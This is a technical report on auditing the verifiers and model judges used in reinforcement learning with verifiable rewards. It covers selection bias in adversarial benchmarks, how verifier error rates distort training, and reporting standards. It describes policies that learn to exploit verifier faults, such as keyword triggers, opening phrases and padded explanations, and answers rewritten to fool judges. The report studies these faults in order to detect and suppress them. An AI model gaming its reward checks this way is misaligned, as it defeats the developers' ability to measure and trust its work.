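In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on two sets of cases, one selected from the judges' own errors and one built without reference to them. The judges had to choose the better of two answers, one of which contained a planted error. The first set consisted of the 245 items, out of 2,092, that at least one judge had misjudged. For the second set, Gemini 2.5 Pro made 139 items harder by adding a minor flaw to the good answer and some correct statements to the bad one.

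The table gives the share of items that each judge got right in both answer orders. The first two columns of results also count reworded and lengthened versions of the items, which the independent set lacks.

| Judge | All 2,092 items | 245 selected on the judges' errors | 139 built independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.3% | 86.0% | 71.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.6% | 73.4% | 62.6% |
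| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.0% | 62.3% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.5% | 63.4% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 25.2% | 51.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 71.3% | 34.7% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.0% | 14.8% | 38.8% |

The best and worst judges are 71 points apart on the selected items and 32 points apart on the independent ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranks second on the selected items, ten points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but fourth on the independent items, 3.6 points behind it. With only 139 independent items, the 95% intervals for the two judges (55% to 71% for Claude and 58% to 75% for Gemini) overlap too much to determine their order.

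Much of the change comes from the mix of planted errors. Invented facts made up a quarter of the full set, 62% of the selected items and 28% of the independent ones. GPT-4o-mini was right on only 12.5% of the selected items with invented facts. Its accuracy on all the selected items, averaged over both orders of the answers, was about 29%. Weighting the four error types equally would raise that to 44%. Its accuracy on the independent items was 51%.

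Claude Haiku 4.5 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 11.3 points on selected items where the bad answer left out an essential condition. On independent items of this type, Sonnet led by 3.4 points, though there were only 30 of them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Haiku's lead did not replicate.

Selecting on the errors of all seven judges is still much fairer than selecting on the errors of one. The selection removes only items that all seven got right, so every judge's error rate rises by the same factor, 2,092/245 or about 8.5, and their ranking stays the same. This holds exactly only for the verdicts Li and colleagues used to select items, which came from the original versions with the answers in one order. An eighth judge would have an unfair advantage on the 245 items, because its errors on the other 1,847 would not count.

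The independent set has limits too. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote it and was also one of the judges, although it came only third in overall accuracy. Scores also depend on which model writes the errors. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the bad answers for 200 of the original items, the judges' scores fell by an average of 17.8 points, even though the new errors were about as subtle as the old ones according to an automatic rating. The judges' ranking was nearly unchanged on most measures, but not for omitted conditions. An independently built set can therefore be used to rank judges, but not to estimate their error rates.

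### Cases rewritten to exploit biases

JudgeBench-Pro is a harder version of JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, built it with an automated search for judges' biases. A language model rewrites the wrong answer to appeal to a known bias, such as a preference for long answers. The judge under study then compares the pair and explains its choice. The rewriting model examines the judge's mistaken explanations for signs of further biases, which the next round can test. Strong language models and human reviewers checked the resulting benchmark of 1,178 pairs.

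Lai and colleagues report that the average error rate of five strong models was 25.9% higher than on JudgeBench and that four of the five did no better than guessing. The search had targeted smaller open models, so the cases were not selected because the strong models failed on them. However, these error rates are for answers rewritten to mislead a judge, which a policy would not normally produce.

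Li and colleagues ran their seven judges on both benchmarks. The ranking by share of pairs judged correctly in both orders was the same on each benchmark, but the gaps between judges changed greatly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led Claude Haiku 4.5 by 1.9 points on JudgeBench and by 18.9 points on JudgeBench-Pro. A developer choosing on price might accept the first gap but not the second, so the choice depends on how often the policy's outputs resemble the rewritten answers.

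### The same verifier before and after repair

Developers who repair a verifier usually rerun it on the errors that prompted the repair. The old version scores 0% on those cases by construction, so almost any change will appear to improve it.

Because of regression to the mean, a verifier whose verdicts vary from run to run will seem to improve when it is rerun on the cases it got wrong, even if nobody has changed it. Suppose a model judge has a 30% chance of error on each borderline case, independently on every run. In one pass over 1,000 such cases, it makes about 300 errors. If the auditor reruns it on those 300, it errs on about 90 and so seems to have fixed 70% of its errors. It would also make about 210 new errors on the 700 cases it first judged correctly, but the auditor does not rerun those.

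The search behind JudgeBench-Pro has a related weakness. Lai and colleagues keep a suspected bias if rewriting answers to exploit it raises a judge's error rate on JudgeBench by any amount. They report that the biases they kept raise the error rate by 6.9 points on average, apparently measured on the same benchmark. Some of that rise is probably due to chance, because biases that raised the error rate by luck were more likely to be kept.

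Rerunning the verifier before recording an error reduces the problem. Suppose that the audit above also contains 100 cases that the judge always gets wrong. The first pass then finds about 400 errors, and a second pass with the same judge would seem to fix 210 of them, or just over half. If the auditor records only cases that the judge gets wrong three times out of three, about 127 remain, including 27 that it got wrong each time by chance. A fourth pass would seem to fix 19 of the 127, or 15%. To remove the rest of the effect, the auditor should run the old and new versions of the judge again on the recorded cases, equally often, and compare only those new results.

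Once developers have tuned a verifier on known cases, its success on those cases no longer measures its robustness. Ray's strict verifiers, for example, accepted none of the generated wrong cases, but those came from a fixed list of mutations. Gupta and Joshi report that judges hardened against known false positives still accepted 8.75% to 31% of the wrong outputs from a fresh search.

Benchmark designers responded to the same problem by repeatedly collecting new questions against updated models. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) used three rounds, each time asking people to write questions that would fool the current model. Before each new round, the researchers retrained the model with the questions from earlier rounds. They describe the result as a "moving target" rather than a static benchmark.

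### How to compare verifiers fairly

An auditor who selects cases by error should select against every verifier in the comparison or against none. In the example, A and B together make errors on 8,500 distinct rollouts. On that combined set, A is wrong 47% of the time and B 71%, which ranks them correctly, but both rates are far too high. Taking equal numbers of errors from each verifier is worse because it shrinks the gap between them. With 500 from each, the error rates would be 62.5% and 68.8%, and if the verifiers had no errors in common, both would be exactly 50%. If a third verifier is added to the comparison, its errors must be added to the set too.

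When a search finds many failures, the auditor should hold back some of them from whoever repairs the verifier. A random split tests whether the repair works on new examples of the same faults. Holding back every example of certain faults is a harder test, suited to a judge that developers have retrained for general robustness. All the cases still come from a search against the old version, so the auditor should not treat the results as the verifier's error rate.

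A new search after the repair should put the same effort into both versions. Bowman and Dahl suggest competitions of this kind, which compare how hard it is to find valid adversarial examples for each system. If 200 attempts on each version find 30 distinct failures in the old one and nine in the new one, the new one is harder to fool by that method. The old cases remain useful as a regression test, which the verifier should pass in full after every change to it.

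To rank verifiers on ordinary work, the auditor should run all of them on the same representative sample and compare their verdicts case by case. The drawback is that this can take many labels. Bowman and Dahl note that a few thousand test examples can detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. This need for labels is one reason adversarial sets are attractive.

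Labelling only the disagreements makes the comparison much cheaper. Cases on which both verifiers are right, or both wrong, contribute nothing to the difference in their accuracy. A and B give different verdicts on 7,000 of the 100,000 rollouts, and nobody needs a gold label to find those. The difference in accuracy is

share of rollouts with different verdicts × (share of those on which A is right − share on which B is right).

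In the example, the difference in accuracy is 7% × (64.3% − 35.7%), or 2.0 points. Labelling a random 400 of the 7,000 disagreements would estimate it to within about 0.7 points either side, assuming that the errors are independent. Reaching the same precision with rollouts drawn at random from the whole log would take about 6,200 labels. VerifyBench-Hard also selects cases on disagreement, but among five fixed judges, so it does not support the same estimate for other pairs of verifiers.

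The same 400 labels show whether each disagreement involves a false positive or a false negative. The auditor can then calculate the difference in FPR, using the representative sample to estimate the total number of wrong rollouts. The disagreements aren't enough to calculate either verifier's own error rate, because they exclude the 1,500 rollouts that both verifiers misjudged.

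## Which result to use for which training decision

A mixed audit produces a representative error rate and failures from the enriched cases, and these can support opposite decisions. One view is that the decision should rest on the representative rate, because it describes the rewards the policy receives. The other is that it should rest on the adversarial result, because training makes rewarded outputs more common, so a rare fault may become common. Experiments support each view for a different kind of error.

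### Random errors and the factor J

Suppose that a verifier's errors are random, so that the chance of an error depends only on whether the output is correct. A correct output then earns an average reward equal to TPR, and a wrong one earns an average equal to FPR. If a share c of the outputs for a prompt are correct, the group's average reward is FPR + c × (TPR − FPR). GRPO subtracts this average from each reward. What remains, on average, is

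(1 − c) × J for a correct output and −c × J for a wrong one, where J = TPR − FPR.

A perfect verifier has a J of 1, so random errors shrink the learning signal by the factor J, which statisticians call Youden's index. (Most versions of GRPO also divide by the group's standard deviation, which adds a further factor.)

Gupta and Joshi describe a theoretical analysis by Rad and colleagues (2026), which predicts that a policy learns at a rate proportional to J when J is positive, drifts when J is zero and collapses when J is negative. Experiments on code generation matched this prediction. In another study in the survey, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, which reduces J to 0.2. The model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. When they reversed the rewards on half the questions, which makes J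 zero, the model learned nothing.

J does not fully predict how training will turn out, even when errors are random. In Lv and colleagues' setting, a different model collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, which corresponds to a J of 0.4. Rad and colleagues also found that false positives lowered the final score more than false negatives did at the same J. With J at 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors. A developer therefore needs the true positive and false positive rates as well as J, the difference between them.

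In the 100,000-rollout example, the true J is 0.92, but the pooled enriched rates give 0.44 because they weight the hard strata far too heavily. A developer who believed the second figure would conclude that the verifier was losing more than half of the learning signal, and might replace it unnecessarily.

### Correcting a score or a gradient

The pooled rates also distort corrected scores. In the earlier calculation, they turned the example's true score of 58.6% into 29%.

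A little algebra shows where the error comes from. If θ is the true share correct, the corrected score is wrong by

[θ × (actual TPR − assumed TPR) + (1 − θ) × (actual FPR − assumed FPR)] / assumed J.

Here the inflated FPR lowers the estimate by 38 points and the understated TPR raises it by 9. Dividing by J magnifies any mismatch, most of all when the verifier is poor.

The same thing happens when the error rates come from another model's outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used two judge models to compare the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true lead was 4.8 points. The table gives the estimated leads with 95% intervals.

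| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Corrected with one shared set of error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Corrected with separate rates for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| Prediction-powered estimate, separate labels | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

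The shared correction made the raw error worse and made the wrong model appear to be the clear winner. The judges were much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Using separate rates removed the false certainty, but dividing by such a small J left an interval too wide to use. The prediction-powered estimate had the right sign but overstated the lead.

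Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values. A large difference rules out a shared correction, but sharing one can be unsafe even when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, where the models were almost level, the interval for the difference in J included zero under both judges. The shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

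Two checkpoints of one policy can differ in the same way, because the kinds of output the policy produces change during training. A developer who wants to report how much the policy has improved therefore needs gold labels for outputs from both checkpoints.

Gradient corrections use the same two numbers. Subtracting FPR from each reward and dividing by J makes the average reward 1 for correct outputs and 0 for wrong ones. With the pooled rates from the example, the gap between those averages would be 2.1 instead of 1, in effect doubling the learning rate. Cai and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, also tested a correction that needs only the false negative rate, which they estimated during training by sending about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small model. When the errors depended on answer format, this correction raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. With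 real verifiers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

The correction can fail even with the true error rates, as it did in a study where the wrong answer keys came from the model's own mistakes. The survey found no test of either correction against errors that a policy can exploit, which are the reason for the opposing view.

### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

Some verifier errors depend on a feature of the output, such as a keyword, which the policy can learn to produce. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in the verifier for a set of arithmetic tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that the harm followed the product of how often the policy produced the trigger at the start and how much more reward the trigger earned than the policy's other outputs. When the verifier wrongly accepted outputs with the trigger "python", pass@1 (the share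 of problems solved at the first attempt) ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. With the opening word "Certainly" as the trigger, pass@1 levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because its reward advantage was too small.

A fault of this kind can have little effect on the overall rates. In the 100,000-rollout example, making the verifier reject every wrong output that matches the exploit pattern would raise J only from 0.92 to 0.94. But the verifier accepts 81% of outputs that match the pattern and 58% of the others, so training will tend to favour the pattern. If the policy came to produce only matching outputs, and their mix stayed the same as now, acceptance would rise from 59% to 81% while the share of correct outputs fell from 59% to 10%.

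Comparing those two acceptance rates requires no gold labels, only a search of the log. The comparison should be between outputs for the same prompts, because GRPO rewards an output for scoring higher than others in its group. A pattern that appears mostly on easy prompts may have a high acceptance rate without giving any advantage.

Policies have found such faults without anyone planting them. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy against a generative verifier they had fine-tuned, the reward kept rising while true correctness fell, starting at around step 450. Simple patterns fooled generative verifiers, which write out their reasoning, in up to 77.9% of cases. A discriminative verifier, which classifies a response directly, resisted the patterns and was not exploited in training. In another run the survey describes, 94% of a policy's outputs became the opening phrase "Thought Process:",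 which the judge accepted.

A policy may learn to exploit the verifier even if exploits are rare when reinforcement learning starts. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned six models on data in which only 1.2% of examples contained an exploit, then applied reinforcement learning. Two of the models began exploiting the verifier within 100 steps, but the other four did so little or not at all, so the outcome depends heavily on the policy.

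Adversarial results also do not reliably predict whether a policy will exploit a verifier during training. One reward model in the survey resisted a gradient-based attack, but a policy trained against it still exploited it. A successful attack may also use an output that the policy will never produce, as in some of the constructed cases discussed earlier.

### A leaky test suite that did little harm

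*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides the best evidence against assuming that training will amplify every false positive. This is the MBPP study whose disputed samples came up earlier in the discussion of labelling errors. Zhang registered the main questions and decision rules before collecting the results.

The experiment compared two sets of training runs that differed only in the tests used for the reward. One set used MBPP's original tests, about three per task, and the other used the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task. Each set had five runs with different random seeds, and each run trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 400 steps on the same 250 tasks. Zhang then scored the trained models from both sets on 292 held-out tasks, using the extra tests.

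Before training, a static audit sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share predicted which tasks would have false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across 216 tasks (95% interval 0.74 to 0.85). The correlation was 0.79 after controlling for task difficulty. On tasks the audit marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others.

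The overall share of false positives among rewarded programs showed no clear growth during training. It was 14.5% in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last, and the interval for the trend included zero. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but held-out accuracy was only 0.20 points lower than with the extra tests. The 95% upper bound on that loss was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance. Both sets of runs improved on the untrained model, so a failure to learn does not explain the small gap.

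"False positive" in these figures means failing the extra tests, which are sometimes wrong too. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded false positives and found that 47.57% were truly wrong code (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). The rest failed for other reasons, such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. The estimate started at 68.84% and fell as the rules for recognising those causes became more complete. About half of the reward counted as undeserved went to code with real bugs, and it still had no measurable effect on average held-out accuracy.

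The reward did sometimes favour those bugs. In 11.9% of the groups with any accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive. Zhang offers evidence that training selected errors the model already made rather than teaching it to exploit the tests. Untrained models produced the same wrong outputs. On the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 wrong programs differed, so the policy had not converged on a single exploit.

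Repeating the design with two other small models gave rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.70, and truly wrong shares of 45.37% and 62.78%. Twelve further runs of 800 steps showed no growth in the share of groups where only false positives passed, but for one of the two models in those runs, the test was too weak to rule out a moderate rise.

These results cover models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short programs, so they don't rule out harm to a larger model on long software tasks. Scores on held-out tasks with leaky tests were also 1.60 points lower under the original tests, which hints at local harm. Zhang treats that finding as exploratory, and the difference was reversed in one of the other models.

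### Telling the two situations apart

The planted trigger and the leaky tests probably differ in how widely one trick works. Adding "python" earned a reward across a whole set of tasks, so every success reinforced the same habit. An MBPP suite that misses a particular bug wrongly rewards only programs with that bug on that task, so learning to pass it helps the policy little on other tasks. No experiment has yet varied this property on its own, but an auditor who finds a constructed case that fools the verifier should try the same trick on 50 or 100 other prompts. If it keeps working, the fault is worth fixing before training, even if the representative FPR is low.

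In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested how much constructed cases can predict. They trained a model to explain the decisions of access-control rules, a task where software can calculate exactly which facts determined each decision. Before training, they ran deliberately imperfect verifiers on explanations written to a known standard, and measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it scored too generously.

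One generous verifier accepted any list of reasons that was sufficient for the decision, even if the list was padded. It scored the worse explanation higher 21% of the time. During training, the policy padded its lists, and the verifier's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. A verifier that checked only the final decision did no better than chance at choosing between explanations. It failed differently in training, giving every output in a group the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from 137 of 150 steps.

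The constructed cases and a short pilot run predicted the types of failure, and those types recurred across nine configurations. The amount of damage also varied, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain why in five planned attempts. An adversarial result can therefore justify a repair or a pilot run, but not a forecast of how much the fault will reduce accuracy.

### Spending audits to change the training

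Gold labels can also change the rewards during training. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that some such outside information is necessary. If the verifier gives the same verdicts in a world where every accepted output is correct and in one where some are wrong, training produces the same log in both, and no monitor that relies on those verdicts alone can tell the two worlds apart.

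One correction uses accepted outputs that an audit has labelled wrong to calculate a change to the model that makes those outputs less likely. It then removes any part of the change that would slow the rise in acceptance, so that probability moves from wrong accepted outputs to correct ones. It was tested on a task of replacing digits according to rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct. With ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of outputs, and 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the audit covered every accepted output and 95.2% when it covered a quarter of them. The proof assumes that the verifier never rejects correct work, and the experiment used a very small model and an exploit placed in the prompt.

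Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied which accepted outputs to check when a reliable check is too expensive to run on all of them. Their answer follows from how GRPO calculates rewards relative to the group. If the verifier accepts k of K outputs for a prompt, each accepted output has an advantage of

√((K − 1) × (K − k) / (K × k)).

In a group of 16, an accepted output's normalized advantage is 3.75 if it is the only one accepted, 0.97 if the verifier accepts eight, 0.25 if it accepts 15, and zero if it accepts all of them. A wrong output accepted alone therefore gets 15 times as much weight in the policy update as one accepted with 14 others. For this reason, Li and colleagues audited the groups with the fewest acceptances first.

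In one experiment, a programming model that was already exploiting its verifier in about a quarter of its outputs was trained for 40 more steps. Without audits, exploits made up 53.4% of outputs in the last ten steps. Auditing a third of accepted outputs, with groups in random order, left exploits at 36% to 52%, depending on the seed. Auditing the groups with low acceptance rates first brought exploits close to zero within about ten steps in all three seeds. It also used about half as many labels, because there were soon fewer accepted outputs to check. Auditing only a tenth of accepted outputs was too little for this method to work.

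The penalty for a caught exploit also mattered. Giving caught exploits only the ordinary failure reward left exploits at 46%, even when the audit targeted low-acceptance groups. If every accepted output in a group is an exploit, this makes all the group's rewards equal, so the group provides no training signal. Li and colleagues instead set the exploit's reward as far below the failure reward as the undeserved reward had been above it, so that training discourages the exploit instead of reinforcing it.

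This allocation is nearly the opposite of Neyman allocation, which is best for estimating a rate and gave most of the labels to ordinary rollouts. Sakib and colleagues, whom Li and colleagues use as a comparison, favoured groups with many acceptances in order to estimate the training signal of a full audit with little variance. Suppressing exploits calls for favouring groups with few acceptances instead.

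Labels from the low-acceptance groups also can't be reweighted to estimate a representative rate, because groups the budget didn't reach had no chance of selection and the audit excludes rejected outputs. Measuring the current FPR and TPR requires a separate random sample.

Targeting low-acceptance groups does not conflict with the earlier advice not to look for faulty test suites on tasks with low pass rates, because the two have different aims. A suite that accepts everything inflates the score and needs repair, but it hardly moves the policy because it gives every output in the group the same reward.

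An unbiased correction is not always the best one for training. In a second environment, Li and colleagues compared their targeted method with two corrections that used inverse-probability weights to match a full audit on average. Both suppressed exploits, but their held-out accuracy ended 6 to 12 points below that of the targeted method. A real full audit ended within about two points of the targeted method, which suggests that the randomness of the weighted corrections lowered their accuracy. In the programming environment, the one weighted correction they compared on held-out accuracy did about as well as the targeted method. The evidence comes from two environments, models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, and a stronger check that Li and colleagues assume is reliable.

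### Matching the decision to the result

To decide whether to stop a run, a developer needs to know the current share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which neither the initial audit nor the training log can provide. In the 100,000-rollout example, this share is 3.4%. Suppose the developer labels 100 random accepted outputs at each check and pauses if eight or more are wrong. If the share is still 3.4%, a check will cause an unnecessary pause about 2% of the time. If it has risen to 10%, one check will detect the rise about 79% of the time. The developer can also count known exploit patterns in the log at every step with almost no effort, which matters because a policy can settle on an exploit within a couple of hundred steps.

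Choosing between verifiers requires both their accuracy on representative answers and their results on hard and adversarial cases. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, the trained model verifier xVerify classified answers far more accurately than the rule-based math-verify, but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. A modest advantage in representative accuracy is therefore a poor reason to accept a verifier that one trick can fool on most prompts.

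| Decision | Result that should govern it | Use of the other result |
|---|---|---|
| Start training | Constructed cases tried on many prompts, with the trigger's frequency and acceptance rate in the policy's own outputs | Representative TPR and FPR show whether J is high enough for the policy to learn |
| Correct a score or gradient | Representative TPR and FPR from the same model and checkpoint | None; pooled enriched rates make the correction wrong |
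| Repair the verifier | Individual failures from the enriched and constructed cases, ranked by their frequency in the log and the reward they gain | A representative sample after the repair shows whether the verifier now rejects more correct work |
| Choose what to audit during training | Accepted outputs in groups with few acceptances | A separate random sample measures the current error rates |
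| Stop training | A fresh random sample of accepted outputs, plus counts of known exploits in the log | A new constructed failure calls for a log search, and for a pause if the pattern is spreading |
| Choose a verifier | A paired comparison on representative outputs, after ruling out any verifier with a widely usable exploit | Searches of equal effort against each candidate look for such exploits |

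## Reporting the two results separately

An audit should report the representative rate and the enriched findings in two blocks, with no figure that combines them, because they inform different decisions. A pooled rate, such as the 45.8% FPR in the 100,000-rollout example, is no use for correcting a score or for identifying which fault to repair.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) separates its results in this way, though for a model rather than a verifier. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations, 82.2% of GPT-5.5's outputs complied with the harassment policy, so 17.8% failed. On conversations resembling ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimates that about 0.056% of turns would potentially violate the same policy. The two failure rates differ by a factor of about 300, no doubt partly because few ordinary conversations involve anything close to harassment. OpenAI warns that error rates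 on the difficult set do not represent average traffic.

The difficult set also shows why auditors should describe the failures in an enriched block as well as count them. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% on hate speech, down from 94.3% for the previous model. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. The score alone would have suggested that the model had got worse.

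### What each block contains

The representative block gives:

- the target population, including the checkpoint
- the verifier's version and settings
- the sampling design, with the size of each stratum and the number of labels from it
- the counts behind every rate, with their denominators
- the weighted TPR, FPR and precision, each with an interval

The enriched block gives, for each source of cases:

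- what it selected on, and which verifier version it selected against
- the search effort, meaning the number of labels and attempts and what the searcher could see
- the failures, sorted by kind and counted
- the discovery yield
- which of the faults also occur in the policy's own outputs, and how often

Labels from strata of the policy's log belong in both blocks. They are weighted in the first block and reported as individual findings in the second. Constructed cases belong only in the second block.

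In the first block, the auditor must also explain what happened when the verifier gave no proper verdict. In medicine, Pavlou and colleagues recommend listing indeterminate results separately and counting each one against the test, so that an indeterminate result in a healthy person becomes a false positive. That rule would mislead in a verifier audit, because a verifier that times out on a wrong rollout usually gives no reward, which is the right outcome. They should record the reward actually given in training and state the number of timeouts beside it.

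### A specimen report

The example report below is for a verifier that checks answers to math problems. It uses the counts from the 100,000-rollout example. The verifier's faults, the 60 edited outputs and the log searches are invented to complete the report.

| Representative estimate | |
|---|---|
| Target population | All 100,000 rollouts that the policy produced at step 400, eight for each of 12,500 training prompts, with the training temperature and length limit |
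| Verifier | Answer checker, version 2.3, with the settings used in training |
| Sampling | 200 rollouts drawn at random from each of three strata: ordinary (90,000 rollouts, weight 450), borderline (9,000, weight 45) and exploit matches (1,000, weight 5) |
| Gold labels | One expert, blind to stratum and verdict; a second expert labelled all uncertain cases and a random tenth of the rest |
| Correct rollouts accepted | Ordinary 118 of 120; borderline 80 of 100; exploit matches 18 of 20 |
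| Wrong rollouts accepted | Ordinary 1 of 80; borderline 20 of 100; exploit matches 144 of 180 |
| Timeouts | 3 of 600, counted as rejections because they earned no reward |
| Weighted TPR | 96.9% (95% interval 94.7% to 99.1%) |
| Weighted FPR | 5.0% (2.6% to 7.4%) |
| Weighted precision | 96.5% (94.8% to 98.1%) |
| Main uncertainty | The single false positive among ordinary rollouts. If the FPR there were at its exact 95% upper limit of 6.8%, the overall FPR would be 9.8%. |

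| Enriched findings: source | Selected on | Selected against | Search effort | Verifier errors | New faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline rollouts | Different verdicts from this checker and a second one | Version 2.3 | 200 labels | 20 false positives, 20 false negatives | 4 (one per 50 labels) |
| Exploit matches | The word "approximately" before the final answer | Version 2.2 | 200 labels | 144 false positives, 2 false negatives | None |
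| Edited outputs | Weaknesses that an engineer saw in the checker's code | Version 2.3 | 60 outputs, one edit each, no retries | 33 false positives | 2 (one per 30 labels) |

| Enriched findings: fault | Errors found | Frequency in the policy's own outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores a wrong sign | 1 ordinary, 14 borderline | About 1.1% of rollouts |
| Ignores a wrong unit | 6 borderline | About 0.3% |
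| Accepts almost any number after "approximately" (known since version 2.2) | 144 exploit matches | About 0.7% |
| Rejects units written in words | 2 ordinary, 12 borderline, 2 exploit matches | About 1.5% |
| Rejects fractions not in lowest terms | 8 borderline | About 0.4% |
| Ignores the number base | 13 of 20 edited outputs | 40 matches in the log, of which 6 were wrong and accepted (0.006%) |
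| Reads "5!" as 5 | 20 of 20 edited outputs | No matches in the log; below 0.024%, even if the fault depends entirely on the prompt |

The enriched findings show how the verifier fails, but not how often it fails in training. The verifier accepted 144 of 180 wrong rollouts that contained "approximately", but only about 2% of all wrong rollouts contain that word. The 33 false positives among 60 edited outputs don't measure the verifier's error rate on outputs the policy produces.

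The exploit matches gave by far the most false positives and no new faults, so the block needs to include the discovery yield as well as the error counts. The frequencies in the fault table come from the weights. The frequencies for the first five faults add up to the 2,070 wrong acceptances and 1,810 wrong rejections used to calculate the representative rates, so a reader can check one block against the other.

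### What existing standards ask for

Medicine has had reporting standards for diagnostic tests since 2003. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) is the current general standard and lists 30 items. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends it to AI systems. *QUADAS-2* (Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues, 2011) instead helps reviewers judge how far a published study may be biased. For verifiers, Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol at the end of their survey.

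The table compares them on the contents of the two blocks, with item numbers in brackets. The STARD-AI wording comes from *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, and the patient selection questions come from *Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies-2 (QUADAS-2) checklist*.

| | STARD 2015 | STARD-AI | QUADAS-2 | Gupta and Joshi |
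|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | Eligibility, setting and dates (6–8) | The same (7–9), and whether the data match the intended use (28) | Do the patients match the review question? | The policy's own outputs at the start and end of training |
| How cases entered | Consecutive, random or convenience series (9) | The same (10) | Random or consecutive sample? Case-control design avoided? | Not covered |
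| Sampling probabilities | Not specifically | Not specifically | No | No |
| Mix of easy and hard cases | Severity and alternative diagnoses (21a, 21b) | The same (26a, 26b) | Only through the match with the review question | Not for verifier errors |
| Counts and intervals | Both (23, 24) | Both (30, 31) | Not a reporting list | Interval, no counts |
| Version of the test | Enough detail to replicate it (10a) | Software version (13) | No | Version and configuration |
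| Version the cases were selected against | No | No | No | No |
| Search effort and distinct failures | No | No | No | Adversarial probes, for model verifiers only |

STARD's items on severity and alternative diagnoses translate well to an audit, where they become the difficulty of the gold-correct rollouts and the kinds of mistake in the gold-wrong ones. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, a similar list, also requires the item on alternative diagnoses. But describing the mix does not correct for it. An auditor could satisfy all these items by describing all three strata, and still print one pooled two-by-two table and quote an FPR of 45.8% with a narrow interval.

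Item 28 of STARD-AI comes closest to covering spectrum bias. It concerns whether the data have the distribution of the target condition expected in the intended population. An auditor might take that distribution to mean only the share of correct rollouts. But a sample with exactly the right share, 58.6%, would still give an FPR of 45.8% if half of its wrong rollouts were exploit matches. An auditor could also satisfy the item by truthfully answering "no", without giving a corrected estimate.

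QUADAS-2's question about case-control designs is too strict. It would count against an audit that sampled by gold label, even though random sampling within each label does not bias TPR or FPR. QUADAS-2 is also too loose because it rates a whole study at once, so a sound representative estimate and a set of hand-picked exploits would get the same rating.

Its successor, *QUADAS-3*, which Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues published in February 2026, removes the second problem by assessing each estimate separately. Reviewers also define an ideal test accuracy trial before they look at any study, which in an audit would mean writing down the target population first. The University of Bristol lists the four domains as participants, index test, target condition and analysis. None of them has an obvious place for search effort or discovery yield, since medical researchers do not normally search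 for patients a test will misclassify.

Gupta and Joshi's protocol is the only one of these designed for verifiers, and it includes adversarial probes and the share of invalid responses alongside the ordinary error rates. Its main gap is the sampling design, because "on the policy's own outputs" would cover both a random sample and 200 outputs picked because they looked odd. It allows J in place of the two error rates, even though the survey reports that false positives do more damage than false negatives at the same J. It also limits the probes to model verifiers, but Abrich's work on software agents showed that rule-based ones need them too.

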